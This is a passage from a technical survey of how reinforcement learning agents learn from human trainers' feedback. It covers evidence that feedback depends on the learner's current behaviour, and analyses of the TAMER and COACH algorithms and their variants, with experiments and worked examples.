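Rahtz, Varma and colleagues then used the method with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to find and eat three apples in a 3D arena. It learned its world model from 160 person-hours of play and its reward model from 10 hours of feedback. To give feedback, contractors drew a curve over each video clip to show how good each moment was. The agent planned 100 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 and ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent moving at random.

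Although the agent could plan ahead, human feedback alone again gave it no reason to finish the task. The contractors followed instructions to draw higher values the closer the agent was to an apple, so the best plan was to walk up to an apple and stand there, because eating it would have ended the reward. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by programming a bonus of 100 for eating an apple. The agent detected that it had eaten one from a sudden drop in predicted reward.

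The need to give the agent a model of its environment in advance has weakened most. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which planning with a learned world model cut the experience needed during reward learning by orders of magnitude. The aircraft's dynamics stay the same while the reward model changes, so the agent does not have to relearn them after each round of feedback.

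Knox and Stone had left open the problem of training a far-sighted agent in a large task with ordinary people's live key presses. Li and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues, and Rahtz and colleagues did not test this either. MacGlashan and colleagues instead argued that, because of positive circuits, feedback should be treated as a comment on the agent's behaviour rather than as a reward.

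## Does feedback depend on what the learner already does?

If feedback is a comment on the learner's behaviour, a trainer might praise a beginner for an action and criticize an expert for the same one. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) distinguishes two models of feedback. In a *policy-independent* model, feedback depends only on the quality of the action, while in a *policy-dependent* model it also depends on the learner's current policy. TAMER's model is policy-independent because it treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy.

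### The same step from three dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog already had some training and was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

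After every step, the trainer gave feedback with a slider that ran from −50 to +50. It was labelled like the one in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

Each trainer watched a dog take three scripted walks, which did not change in response to feedback. The groups differed only in the first two walks, which were bad in the improving condition, alright in the steady condition and good in the degrading condition. On the third walk, every dog took the alright route. All the trainers therefore judged the same first step on that walk, but with different ideas of what the dog usually did.

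The three routes correspond to the flower bed, the long way and the short way in the junction example, so the table also gives the advantage of the long way for each habit the dog might have.

| Condition | First two walks | Advantage in the junction example | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +2 | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
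| Degrading | Good | −1 | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Feedback differed significantly from zero in all three conditions (Wilcoxon signed-rank tests). The evidence was stronger for the steady dogs ($p < 0.01$, two-sided) than for the improving and degrading ones ($p < 0.05$, one-sided). Feedback also differed among the conditions (Kruskal–Wallis test, $p < 0.01$). In pairwise comparisons, the improving condition differed from each of the others ($p < 0.01$, corrected for multiple tests), but the steady and degrading conditions did not differ significantly from each other.

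The change of sign is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, because trainers who applied a fixed standard would have given much the same feedback in every condition. But some trainers must have punished the improving dog's step, because half the group gave +24 or more and the mean was only +9.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part, but the means, standard deviations and test scores would fit groups of roughly 15 to 20. At that size, the margin of error on the difference between the steady and degrading means would be about 15 points, twice the difference itself, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between those two conditions.

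### What do trainers compare the step with?

An advantage compares an action with the dog's past behaviour, so the steady dog should have received about 0 for doing what it always did. Instead, it received the harshest feedback on average. The degrading dog should have received the lowest score, but its average was slightly better than the steady dog's.

Trainers might instead compare the dog's route with the best route. The long way is worse than the best route by 1 whatever the dog's habits are, so all three dogs would receive −1. That would explain why the steady and degrading dogs received criticism of similar size, but not why the improving dog received praise.

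A rising standard fits the signs better. Suppose the trainer expects some progress and sets the baseline a fraction $k$ of the way from the dog's current value to the best possible value:

$$\text{baseline} = V^\pi + k\,(V^* - V^\pi)$$

In the junction example, feedback on the long way is then $2 - 3k$ for the improving dog, $-k$ for the steady dog and $-1$ for the degrading dog. With $k = 0.5$, these values are +0.5, −0.5 and −1. Any value of $k$ between 0 and two-thirds gives the observed signs. The degrading dog should still receive the lowest feedback, but the data are too noisy to rule that out.

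Ordinary strictness would also produce this pattern of positive and negative scores. A trainer who compared the dog with its past behaviour but took 0.5 off every score would give +1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Researchers could test this by blocking the shortest route, so that the alright route became the best available. Trainers should then stop criticizing the steady dog if they were using the best route as all or part of their baseline, but continue if they were only being strict.

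It is also possible that trainers really were harsher on the steady dog. It had repeated the same mistake after feedback on two walks, while the good dog had made only one mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The learner's habits or the last thing the trainer saw?

*Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is the closest thing to a replication. It reports six experiments with 150 people each. Participants watched two recordings of agents playing an Atari game and rated each agent from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The second agent was always middling, while the first was poor, middling or excellent.

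In all three games tested (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people rated the middling play higher after watching a poor player and lower after watching an excellent one. All six differences were significant, with 31 to 41 people in each group after attention checks. In Pong, however, the drop after an excellent player was not quite significant when the score was visible ($p = 0.069$), and there was no clear effect when the second recording came from an agent that had completed 80% of its training.

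These results support the view that earlier behaviour changes feedback, and they show the drop after good behaviour more clearly than the dog experiment did. But they don't explain the harsh feedback for steady dogs. Ramesh and colleagues took their comparison ratings from the first recording the control group watched, so they did not measure how people judge an agent that repeats a mediocre performance.

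Ramesh and colleagues attribute the shift to a *contrast effect*, in which people's judgement moves away from whatever they have just seen. Other researchers have found the same error in judges of Olympic synchronized swimming and in people marking student essays. The effect could also explain much of the result of the dog experiment, since the trainers who praised the improving dog had just watched two bad walks.

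If trainers judge improvement, the learner can get useful information about its own behaviour from their feedback. But a contrast effect could come from watching a different agent, in which case the feedback would mislead the learner. To separate the two, researchers could let trainers learn one dog's habits, then show them another dog's bad walk just before the step they judge. The bad walk would raise their feedback if there is a contrast effect, but not if they are comparing the step with the first dog's own habits.

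### Three patterns in good teaching

Professional animal trainers learn to deliberately give policy-dependent feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues describe three patterns of such feedback from behaviour analysis and show that feedback equal to the advantage would follow all three.

One pattern is to praise a good action less as the learner adopts it. Suppose the dog takes the short way with probability $p$ and the flower bed otherwise. The junction is then worth $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$, and the advantage of the short way is

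$$4 - (1 + 3p) = 3(1-p)$$

The praise starts at 3 and falls as the dog takes the short way more often. It is 1.5 when the dog takes it half the time, 0.3 at 90%, and 0 once the dog always takes it. The trainer therefore has less to do as the dog improves, and training and testing don't need separate phases.

Trainers also scale their feedback to the size of the improvement. A dog that always tramples the flowers would get +2 for trying the long way and +3 for trying the short way. The learner can tell from the difference which changes matter most.

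The remaining pattern is to praise a half-step and later criticize it. For the same dog, the advantage of the long way is

$$3 - (1 + 3p) = 2 - 3p$$

This is positive until the dog takes the short way two-thirds of the time, and negative after that. MacGlashan and colleagues call this pattern "policy shaping", which is unrelated to the Policy Shaping algorithm of Griffith and colleagues. The pattern helps when the learner is unlikely to find the best behaviour on its own, because the trainer can always point to some improvement.

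Gradually withdrawing praise works only if the learner keeps what it has learned. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out that a learner that treats praise as ordinary reward should stop valuing an action once the praise ends. They contrast this with a toddler whose mother encourages her to keep trying to open a box. The child keeps trying after her mother leaves because she took the encouragement as a sign that she was on the right track.

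### Fading praise or tired trainers?

Researchers had seen feedback decline in earlier work, most notably with the chat-room agent Cobot. Ho and colleagues later measured such a decline in experiments with a single, steadily improving dog. On a scale from −1 to +1, rewards for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.03 a day in the shorter version and 0.05 a day in the longer one. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* suggests that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

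Feedback declined much less than it would have if people had been judging the advantage. After seven perfect days, the advantage of a correct step should be 0, but people still gave about 0.43, close to the slider's mark for "Good dog". Most of their praise therefore seems to have been for doing the right thing, and a smaller part depended on progress.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that praise can also fade because the trainer is tired. A tired trainer might leave the slider near the middle. But tiredness alone would not make trainers praise a step from one dog and scold another for the same step, especially after only three walks. Knox and colleagues found in their Tetris study that an agent's mistakes can prompt trainers to give more feedback, so a quiet trainer may still be paying attention.

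Either explanation could explain the slow decline over many days. They differ in how the trainer would respond when a well-trained dog suddenly makes a mistake. An exhausted trainer would respond weakly, while one who compares the dog with its usual behaviour would criticize it strongly.

### How well do trainers know the learner's habits?

Trainers can only infer the learner's habits from its actions, but they are good at judging its overall ability. In Ho and colleagues' two single-dog experiments, trainers' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its true ability at an average of 0.95 and 0.93. Trainers were much worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49, although an earlier analysis of the first experiment gave 0.85.

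An advantage depends on the dog's habits at each junction, so even an accurate overall rating is not enough to work it out. A trainer might know that a dog gets most steps right without knowing which mistake it tends to make at a particular junction.

Some designers make the learner's policy easier to read. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) always takes its most probable action, because random mixtures of actions would confuse the trainer. But the trainer then can't see how close the agent is to switching to another action. If a dog's policy gives the flower bed a probability of 60% and the short way 40%, the junction is worth 2.2 and the long way has an advantage of +0.8. A trainer who only sees the dog choose the flower bed would put the long way's advantage at +2.

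In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) suggest that observers may also credit an agent with more deliberate strategy than it has. They interviewed nine people as they watched recordings of a simple learning agent, then surveyed 34 others about two agents. One interviewee thought the agent followed a system of moves, and another thought it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. Nobody in the study gave feedback, so it doesn't show how such mistakes affect teaching.

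Showing trainers the learner's internal state may not help much. Chuang (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, showed people in real time how each possible signal would change a Q-learning agent's internal state, and found that this helped them only weakly. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than how users can tell whether their feedback improved the policy.

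### Old labels and new ones

Policy-dependent feedback causes problems for a learner that stores labels and compares them later. Suppose a dog that always walks through the flower bed tries the other two routes, and the trainer gives +2 for the long way and +3 for the short way. The dog adopts the short way, and the trainer then gives 0 for it because it has become normal. If the dog returns to the long way, the trainer gives −1. Each new label moves that route's stored score halfway towards the label, and the dog always takes the route with the highest score.

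| Walk | Route taken | New label | Stored score, long way | Stored score, short way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | Short way | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Long way | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Short way | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Short way | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 5 | Long way | −1 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| 6 | Short way | 0 | −0.25 | 0.19 |

The dog goes back to the worse route twice, although every label was correct when the trainer gave it. The trainer gave the old +2 by comparing the long way with trampling the flowers, and the new 0 by comparing the short way with itself. Only new criticism of the long way corrects the scores.

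The route through the flower bed also earned 0 when it was the dog's habit, so the score for the best route gradually falls towards the score for the worst. A small error could then send the dog back into the flowers.

If the trainer stopped pressing keys, the original TAMER would ignore the silence and the short way would keep its score of 3. But if the trainer gave faint praise, two labels of +1 would lower that score to 2 and then to 1.5. The long way's score is 2, so the dog would switch to it even though the trainer had praised the right route.

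The same problem arises when a learner counts labels as "right" or "wrong". If the trainer praises the long route twice as a partial improvement, a Policy Shaping learner will treat that route as probably optimal, and the trainer will need two criticisms to cancel the praise.

Ramesh and colleagues simulated trainers who gave an agent lower ratings because of its past performance, and found that this could reduce the agent's performance in Atari games by up to 98%. This is a worst case with simulated trainers, but it shows how badly an agent can learn when feedback drifts and the algorithm does not correct for it.

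Giving more weight to recent labels limits the damage. Chuang found that people taught Q-learning agents relatively well when the agents had a high learning rate, which gives new feedback more weight, and a low discount factor. If the dog in the table replaced its old score for an action with each new label, a single criticism would put the long way below the short way for good, but the short way and the flower bed would still both have a score of 0. COACH avoids comparing old labels with new ones by using each label to adjust the policy directly instead of storing it as an estimate of the action's value.

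## How does COACH use feedback as an advantage, and when does it fail?

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, puts the trainer in the place of one half of a standard learning system. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate, $V$, of how good each state is. After every step the critic computes an error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

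which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than $V$ implied. If $V$ is accurate, $\delta$ averages out at the advantage of the action, and the algorithm uses it to strengthen or weaken that action. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if trainers' feedback already resembles an advantage, the agent can use it in place of $\delta$ and do without a critic.

In robotics, COACH is also the name of a different algorithm, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, in which the trainer tells the agent to increase or decrease an action instead of judging it (*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, 2019). The neural-network version in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is also called "Deep COACH".

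### Putting feedback into the policy gradient

A policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. To improve it, the agent needs to know how a small change in each number would affect its expected return, $\rho$. MacGlashan and colleagues start from a 1999 result by Sutton and colleagues:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi(a|s)\; Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a|s)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more likely.

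Subtracting a baseline $v(s)$ from every action value in a state leaves the result unchanged, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi(a|s)\, v(s) = v(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a|s) = v(s)\, \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The agent can't compute the whole gradient, but it can follow it on average by adjusting $\theta$ after each action it takes:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

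Dividing by $\pi(a|s)$ corrects for the agent taking some actions more often than others. The feedback $f$ can be any signal whose average is $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$, where $v(s)$ is a baseline. If the baseline is $V^\pi(s)$, that average is the advantage, which COACH gets from the trainer's feedback.

In this form COACH is as myopic as TAMER. Each update uses one signal for one action and doesn't add up later signals, so an action's future consequences affect the update only if the trainer's feedback reflects them.

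### One update at the junction

Suppose the dog at the junction has a numerical preference for each route and chooses by a *softmax* rule, which makes each route's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its preference. The update then adds $\alpha f (1 - \pi)$ to the chosen route's preference and subtracts $\alpha f \pi$ from every other route's preference, where $\pi$ is the probability of the route whose preference is being updated.

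The dog currently takes the flower bed 60% of the time, the long way 30% and the short way 10%. The routes are worth 1, 3 and 4, so the junction is worth 1.9. The dog tries the long way, and a trainer who gives exact advantages signals +1.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the update has these effects:

| Route | Probability before | Advantage before | Change in preference | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
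| Flower bed | 60% | −0.9 | −0.33 | 44.6% |
| Long way | 30% | +1.1 | +0.385 | 45.6% |
| Short way | 10% | +2.1 | −0.055 | 9.8% |

The junction is now worth about 2.2, so the same choice would next earn only about +0.8.

The short way lost a little ground here only because the dog didn't try it. Over many walks, the average change in the preference for route $a$ is

$$\alpha\, \pi(a|s)\,\big[f(s,a) - \bar f(s)\big]$$

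where $\bar f(s)$ is the average feedback the dog receives at the junction. For the short way this comes to $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2.1$, or about +0.1. Routes with above-average feedback gain and the rest lose.

A trainer who adds the same bonus to every route therefore does no harm on average, although individual updates become less reliable. With a bonus of 1, the walk through the flowers would earn +0.1 and become slightly more likely each time the dog took it. The larger rewards for the other routes would outweigh this, but only if the dog kept trying them.

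### What the convergence claim requires

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals $Q^\pi$ or $A^\pi$. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies this guarantee as local convergence of the policy-gradient update, which doesn't ensure the best policy for the original task.

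To give such feedback, the trainer has to watch the learner and estimate its policy, including the mistakes it will make after the action. If a dog took the short way but always lay down halfway, the trainer should rate its first step as worth nothing.

Random errors in this estimate matter little because the proof only needs the feedback to be right on average. Systematic errors can violate that condition. For example, a trainer might praise the long way and the short way equally because both avoid the flowers. Equal praise gives the long way a larger bonus, so the dog has no reason to prefer the short one.

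The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the trainer signalled $Q^*$ at the junction, the average update would still favour the short way, because it would get the highest feedback. COACH can therefore learn from a trainer who applies a fixed standard, but MacGlashan and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that case.

### Feedback in real time

A robot may act dozens of times a second, while its trainer presses a button now and then. Real-time COACH deals with this in two ways. It applies each signal to the action from $d$ steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also shares the signal with still earlier actions through an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of the directions that would make recent actions more likely:

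$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}{\pi(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

$\lambda$ sets how quickly credit fades. At $\lambda = 0$, only the action from $d$ steps ago gets credit, while at $\lambda = 1$ every action before it gets full credit too.

Real-time COACH keeps several traces with different values of $\lambda$, and the trainer chooses between them, for instance by pressing different buttons. On the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained, each step lasted 33 milliseconds and $d$ was 6, a delay of about 0.2 seconds. The +1 and −1 buttons used $\lambda = 0.95$, which halves the credit roughly every half second. The +4 button used $\lambda = 0.9999$, which still gives an action from two minutes earlier about 70% of the credit, so one press rewards almost everything the robot has done in a short lesson.

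A long trace lets the trainer reward a result after it happens, without having foreseen it. But it also credits each action with later feedback, so COACH adds up feedback over time. Adding exact advantages is safe because later ones average zero under the learner's own policy. It is no longer safe when the advantages include a bonus, because the later ones then need not average zero.

Suppose the trainer adds 1 to the advantage at every step of the dog's walk. At the junction, the short way's advantage is always 1 higher than the long way's, however the dog currently behaves. But the long way takes two more steps, so the dog collects two more bonuses. At $\lambda = 0.95$, these add $0.95^4 + 0.95^5$, or about 1.59, to the credit for choosing the long way. This exceeds the short way's lead of 1, so the dog gradually comes to favour the long way. The same happens at any $\lambda$ above about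 0.86. A long trace therefore exposes the agent to positive circuits again.

### Three algorithms in a simulated grid

To compare COACH with Q-learning and TAMER, MacGlashan and colleagues used a grid of 8 by 5 cells. Reaching the goal at the far end of the bottom row earned +5, and each of the six cells in between cost 1, so the agent had to go round them. A program gave the feedback in one of three styles:

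- *Task feedback* was the reward itself: +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere.
- *Action feedback* added +1 whenever the agent's action matched an optimal policy.
- *Improvement feedback* was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy.

The team ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times, stopping any episode at 1,000 steps, and compared the median number of steps to the goal. COACH used a trace with $\lambda = 0$.

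| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Performed poorly |
| Action | Failed because of positive circuits | Learned well, slightly ahead of COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Struggled for most of training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, then a median close to COACH's after about 10 episodes; 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

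Each algorithm did best with the feedback its designers had assumed. COACH worked with both action feedback and improvement feedback, which matters because a designer can't choose a trainer's style. But task feedback required a different setting, $\lambda = 0.9$, with which COACH learned reasonable behaviour in a follow-up run, though more slowly than Q-learning. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how well that setting worked with action feedback, whose positive circuits had made Q-learning fail.

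The program that gave improvement feedback had exact access to the learner's policy, which no person could have. COACH's best result therefore confirms the derivation but does not show how well COACH would learn from a human's estimate of improvement.

TAMER's failures are harder to interpret because of the update rule that MacGlashan and colleagues print for it:

$$\Delta R_H(s,a) = \alpha f$$

This rule omits TAMER's usual prediction error, $f - R_H(s,a)$, so $R_H$ is a running total of feedback. Any praise raises it, however faint, and a signal of 0 does not change it. MacGlashan and colleagues criticize TAMER because mild praise can lower an action's score, but that could not happen under this rule.

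With exact advantages, the printed TAMER rule is nearly the same as COACH, because on average both change the score for an action by $\alpha\,\pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)$. The algorithms also differed in step size, which was 0.2 for TAMER and 0.05 for COACH, and in how they chose actions from the scores. TAMER took the highest-rated action 80% of the time and acted at random otherwise, whereas COACH used softmax. If the team ran the rule as printed, those differences must explain why 29% of TAMER's runs never improved, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether feedback is a value or an advantage.

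The formula may be a misprint. If the team used the usual rule, TAMER may have failed because it compared old labels with new ones. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) offers some independent support for this. It describes TAMER with its error term and reports that TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in a 10-by-10 grid, though it tested only ten copies of each agent.

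### Five lessons for a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also taught a real robot, a TurtleBot, which is a small wheeled base with a camera. It could move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller and couldn't see the image features the robot based its choices on.

In three of the lessons, the robot learned to follow a pink ball, to hide from it, or to approach it from afar and back away when close. The other two combined simpler skills. In one, the trainer taught the robot to go to the ball and turn away when near, then to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then pressed +4 to reward the whole approach. The robot later went to the cylinder without the ball.

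COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time to check it. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones, and it often forgot earlier training while learning something new. In the back-and-forth task, training on the cylinder made it forget part of what it had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course.

MacGlashan and colleagues then set up a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned an action. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it moved forward. The press was positive but much weaker than the feedback TAMER predicted, so it lowered the score for staying below the score for moving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying would have made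 staying more likely.

One of the researchers did all the training. This is enough to show that COACH works on a fast robot with noisy vision and that TAMER's failure is real, since it follows from the arithmetic. But the study reports no success rates, and the trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the teaching patterns it was built for, such as withdrawing praise as the robot improved. A trainer who wanted TAMER to succeed could have kept praising the robot strongly. The results therefore don't show that COACH is better for ordinary users.

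The comparison between COACH and TAMER does not isolate the benefit of treating feedback as an advantage. TAMER divided each button press among actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it could not reward a long approach to the cylinder. COACH could, because its +4 button used a long trace. Its success in the lure lesson shows the value of that trace, and the +4 press was closer to a reward for finishing the task than to a comment on one step.

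The robot also used a different update from the one in the derivation. MacGlashan and colleagues chose a variant that changes action preferences directly, because it responds faster. The lessons are evidence that the approach is practical, but they don't test the convergence claim.

### A missing discount

Shah and colleagues found a gap in that claim. The policy gradient weights each state by $d^\pi(s)$, in which a visit at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$. COACH updates as the agent acts and gives feedback at step 10 the same weight as feedback at step 0, so on average it doesn't follow the gradient of the discounted return.

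Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two directions. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only when $\gamma$ is above 0.6. According to them, COACH behaves as though $\gamma$ were 1 and always goes left. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, for example, it gets a return of 7 instead of 10.

That conclusion depends on the trace. When the feedback is ordinary reward, an action at COACH's junction gets credit for the next reward multiplied by $\lambda$, so going left gets a credit of $4 + 10\lambda$. COACH goes left if $\lambda$ is above 0.6 and right if it is below. A designer who knew $\gamma$ could set $\lambda$ to match. But the trace can't correct the weighting of states, because it only affects how credit fades backwards from a signal.

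The weighting does no harm if each state has its own parameters, because extra weight on a state then only speeds up learning there. When states share parameters, as in any policy that generalizes from images, too much weight on one state can make the policy worse in another. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) gives an extreme example in which the agent must use the same action probabilities in every state. One action is better both immediately and in the long run, but updates that ignore the discount lead the agent to always choose the other.

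*A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) observes that most modern policy-gradient methods drop the same factor that COACH does to make learning more stable, and lose the guarantee that goes with it.

Shah and colleagues examined three kinds of feedback: the task's own reward, a label of 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's target policy, and the advantage. They write in their abstract that COACH can be suboptimal under all three, but in the body of the paper they expect it to converge under advantage feedback, citing MacGlashan and colleagues' argument. The abstract's claim is safer, because that argument depends on the agent visiting states in the discounted proportions $d^\pi(s)$, and an agent that simply acts in the world doesn't.

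### What episodic COACH proves

To restore the guarantee, Shah and colleagues proposed episodic COACH, or E-COACH. It starts a fresh trace in each episode, never lets credit fade within the episode, and multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

$$e \leftarrow e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \gamma^t f e$$

Under reward feedback, each action gets credit for the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. The average update is the same as in REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, so E-COACH also converges to a local optimum or a saddle point. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but some small change could still improve the policy. Under advantage feedback, the later signals average zero, so each action gets credit only for its own advantage.

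With 1-or-0 labels, an agent that always matches the target policy earns a total of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$, and each mismatch removes a term. The policy with the highest total is therefore the one the trainer wants.

This last argument assumes that the labels never stop. Suppose an agent stands four steps from a goal that ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If it walks straight there, it earns four labels of 1, worth about 3.9. If it keeps alternating one correct step with one step back, it earns a 1 every other step forever, worth about 50. The agent would learn to pace back and forth, for the same reason that Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents circled. The theorem covers a task with a goal only if the agent keeps earning 1 after reaching the goal.

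In Shah and colleagues' grid test, E-COACH and Q-learning both maximized reward under every kind of feedback tested, so this problem did not appear. The test supports the proofs in a simple setting with perfectly consistent feedback. It didn't include the original COACH, so it can't show that E-COACH learns better than the original.

The added factor also creates a practical problem. A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds takes about 1,800 steps in a minute of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, feedback after the first minute would count for about a hundred-millionth of its original weight, and the trainer's button presses would seem to do nothing. E-COACH suits tasks with short episodes and frequent restarts, but not a continuous lesson like the TurtleBot's.

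### Old feedback in a neural network

In 2019, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* extended COACH to policies that work from raw images. Its agent, Deep COACH, learned two tasks in the video game Minecraft: walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room. Two of the researchers trained it, using fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. They slowed the game down so they had time to react.

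The original COACH, with a simpler linear policy, often failed to reach the block. Sometimes it became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. The researchers suspected that the cause was mapping large images to a handful of actions, but the softmax update also contributes. It changes the preference for the chosen action in proportion to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is that action's probability, so punishing an action with a probability of 99% has only a fiftieth of the effect it would have at 50%. Deep COACH counters this with a strong *entropy* term, which keeps the probabilities close to equal so that a few feedback signals can change which action is most likely.

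To get more from each signal, Deep COACH stores it with up to ten of the steps that led to it and reuses it in later updates. This fits poorly with the idea behind COACH, because replayed praise may strengthen an action that the trainer would now criticize. Deep COACH adjusts stored signals for changes in how likely the agent is to take the action, but it can't adjust for changes in how the trainer would judge that action.

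The researchers saw brief lapses late in the patrol task, when the agent crossed the middle of the room, which they attributed to updates from stored experience. The agent usually recovered within a few updates. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, sometimes forgot learned behavior permanently. The study had five runs of the navigation task, three of the patrol task, and no outside trainers, so it is more an early demonstration than a measure of the method's reliability.

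Li, Das and Taylor (2024) tested Deep COACH with incorrect feedback in *CANDERE-COACH*, using a program as the teacher and reversing up to 40% of its signals at random. With unlimited feedback, the agent still learned to balance a pole on a cart, though slowly. This is expected, because reversing 40% of the signals leaves the average update pointing in the right direction, at a fifth of its original size. When feedback was limited, the agent lost what it had learned.

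Li and colleagues added a classifier that learns from a small set of reliable labels, then reverses new signals that look wrong. The agent could then learn the pole task with 40% of the feedback reversed. In the harder task of landing a spacecraft, it met the success criterion with 30% reversed but not with 40%. The method assumes that each action in each state has a single correct label. Policy-dependent feedback breaks that assumption, so the classifier could mistake a change in the trainer's standard for an error.

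*Pref-GUIDE* accounts for changes in the trainer's standards by converting feedback into comparisons between actions that the trainer judged close together in time. It builds on *GUIDE* (2024), which trains a model to imitate the trainer's feedback so that the agent can keep learning after the trainer stops. COACH has no such model, so its policy has no new feedback to learn from after the trainer stops.

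## How good can an agent become on trainer feedback alone?

An agent that learns only from a trainer stops improving when the trainer has no more useful feedback to give. In TAMER's first large test on Tetris, most of the nine trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better.

### Fast starts and early plateaus

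Each Tetris trainer did two practice runs, and Knox and Stone reported the results of the third run. In the third game of that run, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for algorithms that learn from the game's score, without a trainer.

| Method | Average lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
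| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods are forms of *policy search*. They play whole games with many sets of weights and use the best-scoring sets to choose which to try next. They had learned almost nothing by the time the TAMER agents stopped improving, but eventually cleared more than 5,000 times as many lines as those agents did.

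The TAMER average is rough because Tetris scores vary widely. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which added about 90 lines to the average for that game. But luck of this kind could not close a gap of several thousandfold.

In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three TAMER agents, the first as practice, giving each agent 20 attempts at driving out of the valley. Knox and Stone compared the TAMER agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. Both versions learned from a penalty of 1 per step. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout. They beat the second for the first five attempts and then performed about as well as it did.

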